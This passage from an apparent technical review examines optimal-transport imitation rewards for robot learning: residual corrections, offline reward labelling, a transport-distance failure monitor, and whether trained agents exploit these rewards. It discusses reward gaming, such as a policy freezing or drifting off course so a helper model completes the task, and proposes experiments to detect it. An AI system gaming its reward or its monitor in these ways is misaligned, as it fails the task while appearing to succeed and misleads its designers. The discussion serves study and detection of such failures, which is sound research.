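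If the correction can take any value, the residual policy can still produce any behaviour. For example, it can output −a_b, which cancels the base action and leaves the robot standing still. The designer has to limit the corrections to rule out such policies.

Haldar and colleagues limited the search by choosing which dimensions the agent could adjust. In a task that involved flipping a bagel with a spatula, the most restricted version corrected only the vertical motion. The base policy still controlled the horizontal motion, so the agent could not stop moving sideways, although it could still hold the spatula at the wrong height. The restriction sped up learning. Limiting the corrections also made practice safer for the robot hand, whose fingers collided when Regularized Optimal Transport explored every dimension.

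The result depends heavily on the base policy. The table shows successes out of ten trials for two tasks, before and after training the residual policy.

| Base policy | Bagel, before | Bagel, after | Dollar bill, before | Dollar bill, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of the expert's actions | 1 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| Behaviour cloning | 3 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Lookup, using the cloning encoder | 3 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
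| None | – | 0 | – | 0 |

A base policy that usually fails can still be useful if small corrections can fix it. Its initial success rate is only a rough guide to whether they can. On the task of picking up a dollar bill, replay went from two successes to eight, while lookup went from one to none. The failures could mean that the agents had too little practice to find a good correction, or that some other behaviour earned more reward.

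A tight restriction can also exclude good policies. After a demonstration with a bagel, FISH could not learn to flip a flatbread, which is softer and needs a different technique. A penalty that pulled the corrections towards zero, with the same adaptive weight as the cloning loss, reduced success on the bagel from 9 to 4 trials out of 10 and on the bill from 8 to 4. The corrections became too small to improve much on the base policy.

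### Learning from recorded trajectories

With Optimal Transport Reward labelling, the agent does not search the environment at all. Luo and colleagues label recorded trajectories with transport rewards, then train an existing offline reinforcement learning algorithm on them.

The main experiments use implicit Q-learning, which trains the policy to imitate recorded actions but gives more weight to those that seem better than usual for the state. On the locomotion tasks, the weight is proportional to exp(3A), where A is the action's estimated value minus the state's estimated value. The rewards can change which recorded actions the policy imitates most, but they don't directly train it to take unrecorded ones.

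The table compares transport rewards with the true rewards. Each entry is the total score over several datasets, and a score of 100 on one dataset is roughly expert performance.

| Benchmark | True rewards | Transport, 1 demonstration | Transport, 10 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion, 9 datasets | 692.4 | 685.5 | 694.3 |
| Antmaze, 6 datasets | 378.0 | 384.0 | 398.2 |
| Adroit robot hand, 8 datasets | 118.1 | 122.2 | 118.8 |

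The Adroit result is less informative than it looks. More than 90% of each total comes from the two datasets in which the hand turns a pen. On the other six, scores were close to zero even with the true rewards.

With a different offline learner, TD3-BC, the locomotion total was 656.9 for transport rewards and 692.3 for true rewards, so how closely the two match depends partly on the learner. The datasets also suited the method, because Luo and colleagues used each dataset's best episode as the demonstration, so the data always contained the behaviour to be imitated.

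The main difficulty on these benchmarks may be finding the good recordings. Behaviour cloning scored a total of 466.7 across the locomotion datasets when trained on all the trajectories, and 666.2 when trained on only the best tenth by true return. A reward that separates good recordings from bad ones would therefore achieve much of the gain, even if it overrated behaviour that nobody had recorded. This helps to explain why a uniform coupling did almost as well as an optimised one.

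Mistaken labels are less dangerous here. Suppose a simplified learner copies the stored trajectory with the highest label, and every label is within δ of the trajectory's true value. The copied trajectory is then at most 2δ worse than the best one in the dataset. This bound requires accurate labels only for the stored trajectories. An online learner would need accurate labels for every trajectory it could produce, and its search tends to find those whose reward is too high.

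This guarantee helps little if the labels on the stored data are badly wrong. Suppose a dataset includes recordings of an arm that froze at its starting position, and nearest-neighbour matching scores them above recordings that complete the task with small deviations. A learner trained on these labels will favour freezing without having to discover it. Real offline learners also combine parts of different trajectories and act in states between recorded ones, so they can produce behaviour that no recording contains.

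Luo and colleagues' experiments show how much the type of reward error matters. One method, UDS, gave every unlabelled transition the minimum reward, so its labels could not distinguish one unlabelled recording from another. It still totalled 494.9 on locomotion, slightly above cloning. Another method, ORIL, used a learned reward that misled the learner on some datasets. On Hopper medium-expert, it scored 29.7, against 52.5 for cloning.

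Greedy transport matching did even worse when Luo and colleagues used it to label the same datasets from states alone. With ten demonstrations, it scored between −2.3 and 2.1 on all nine datasets, where a random policy scores 0. The researchers suggest that the solver and the ground cost may be responsible. The scores are so low that an implementation fault is also possible, since UDS's uninformative labels did far less damage. Whatever the cause, training on fixed data does not guarantee a policy as good as the data.

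Luu, Ton and colleagues (2026), in *Progress-Guided Preference Generation for Aligning Generative Control Policies*, train a policy on fixed recordings and penalize it for moving away from the starting policy. They use ORCA, the ordered coverage score, to compare segments of recorded attempts, and prefer the segment in which the score rises more. They then train the policy to make the preferred segment more likely, relative to a frozen reference policy. A recording can still mislead this method, because if a robot reaches the goal, leaves and comes back, the return counts as new progress. But the policy cannot collect more such segments, as an online agent could.

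### Using transport to monitor the agent

A designer can also use transport distance to detect trouble without rewarding the agent for reducing it. *Accelerating Robotic Reinforcement Learning with Agent Guidance* (Chen, Zou and colleagues, 2026) does this with a failure detector called FLOAT, which computes the transport distance from the current attempt to the nearest demonstration. If this distance exceeds the 95th percentile of the distances between demonstrations, the robot pauses and queries a vision-language model. The model either suggests positions for the arm to move to or marks out a region that the arm must stay inside.

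The policy trains on a reward from a separate classifier, not on this distance. The classifier uses images to classify whether the task has succeeded. For inserting a USB connector and hanging a decorative knot, the reward is 1 on success and 0 otherwise. For folding a towel, it is 10 on success and −0.1 at every other step.

This separation limits the damage from errors in the distance measurement. A parked robot that looks close to the demonstrations may not trigger the alarm, but it earns no success reward. The distance still influences training indirectly, because it determines when the model takes over, and the model's actions enter the data the policy learns from. A policy could benefit from drifting off course if the model then completed the task for it. There was no sign of this on the USB task, where requests for help stopped by the 45th attempt, or on the knot task, where they were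 rare by about the 100th. On the towel task, they fluctuated but declined overall.

As written, the formula for FLOAT's monitor compares the attempt so far with whole demonstrations. In the running example, even a perfect copy has a distance of 5/3 after its first state, because that one state must match all three of the expert's. A threshold based on complete demonstrations would therefore raise the alarm at the start of every episode. A practical monitor has to compare corresponding parts of the trajectories or adjust the threshold over time.

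The system learned the USB task in 8 minutes and the knot task in 50, and it succeeded in all ten test trials of each. These results show that the whole system works, but not how much the transport monitor contributed.

### Do trained agents exploit transport rewards?

An experiment can show exploitation only if it reports both the agent's transport score and whether the agent did the task. Four of the studies discussed so far report a transport score and a task return, and only one has possible cases of a trained agent scoring well while failing the task.

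In Papagiannis and Li's study, agents trained on a fixed cosine cost had a low transport cost but a very poor return, once on Hopper and once on HalfCheetah. Both results may be reporting errors.

The other three studies found that good transport scores went with good returns. Dadashi and colleagues compared trained agents with the expert on both measures. Chang and colleagues used noisy versions of the expert's policy, and Luo and colleagues used recorded trajectories. The last two studies are weaker evidence against exploitation, because no agent had searched for trajectories whose transport rewards were too high.

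At least seven further studies report failures only as low success or low return: the papers on Regularized Optimal Transport and FISH, separate experiments by Dong, Fu and Liu and their respective colleagues, *FOCUS*, and *Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video*. Some of these failures look suspicious, such as Regularized Optimal Transport doing much worse than usual at pressing a switch, where the camera image barely shows whether the press succeeded. But none of the seven shows that a failed agent outscored a faithful imitation. Luu and colleagues write that transport methods are prone to abandoning the goal, but they cite the misaligned-video paper for this, so their statement is not independent evidence.

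An agent's behaviour alone does not show whether a transport reward caused it to skip a grasp. On the towel task, Chen and colleagues found that the gripper at first went straight to the target corner without picking up the towel. Agents trained on transport rewards make similar empty-handed movements, but this policy's reward came from a success classifier. An agent can skip a grasp under any reward if it has learned too little.

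Few cases of exploitation have been confirmed, but this is weak evidence that it is rare, because most experiments did not measure it and the restrictions in successful systems may have prevented it. A more direct test would start with a successful agent and its trained critic, remove the cloning loss or the limits on corrections, and continue training while recording both transport reward and task success. If the reward rose while success fell, the agent would be exploiting the reward. If both fell, the problem would be in the learner. The ablation in Regularized Optimal Transport could not distinguish these cases because it began with an untrained critic.
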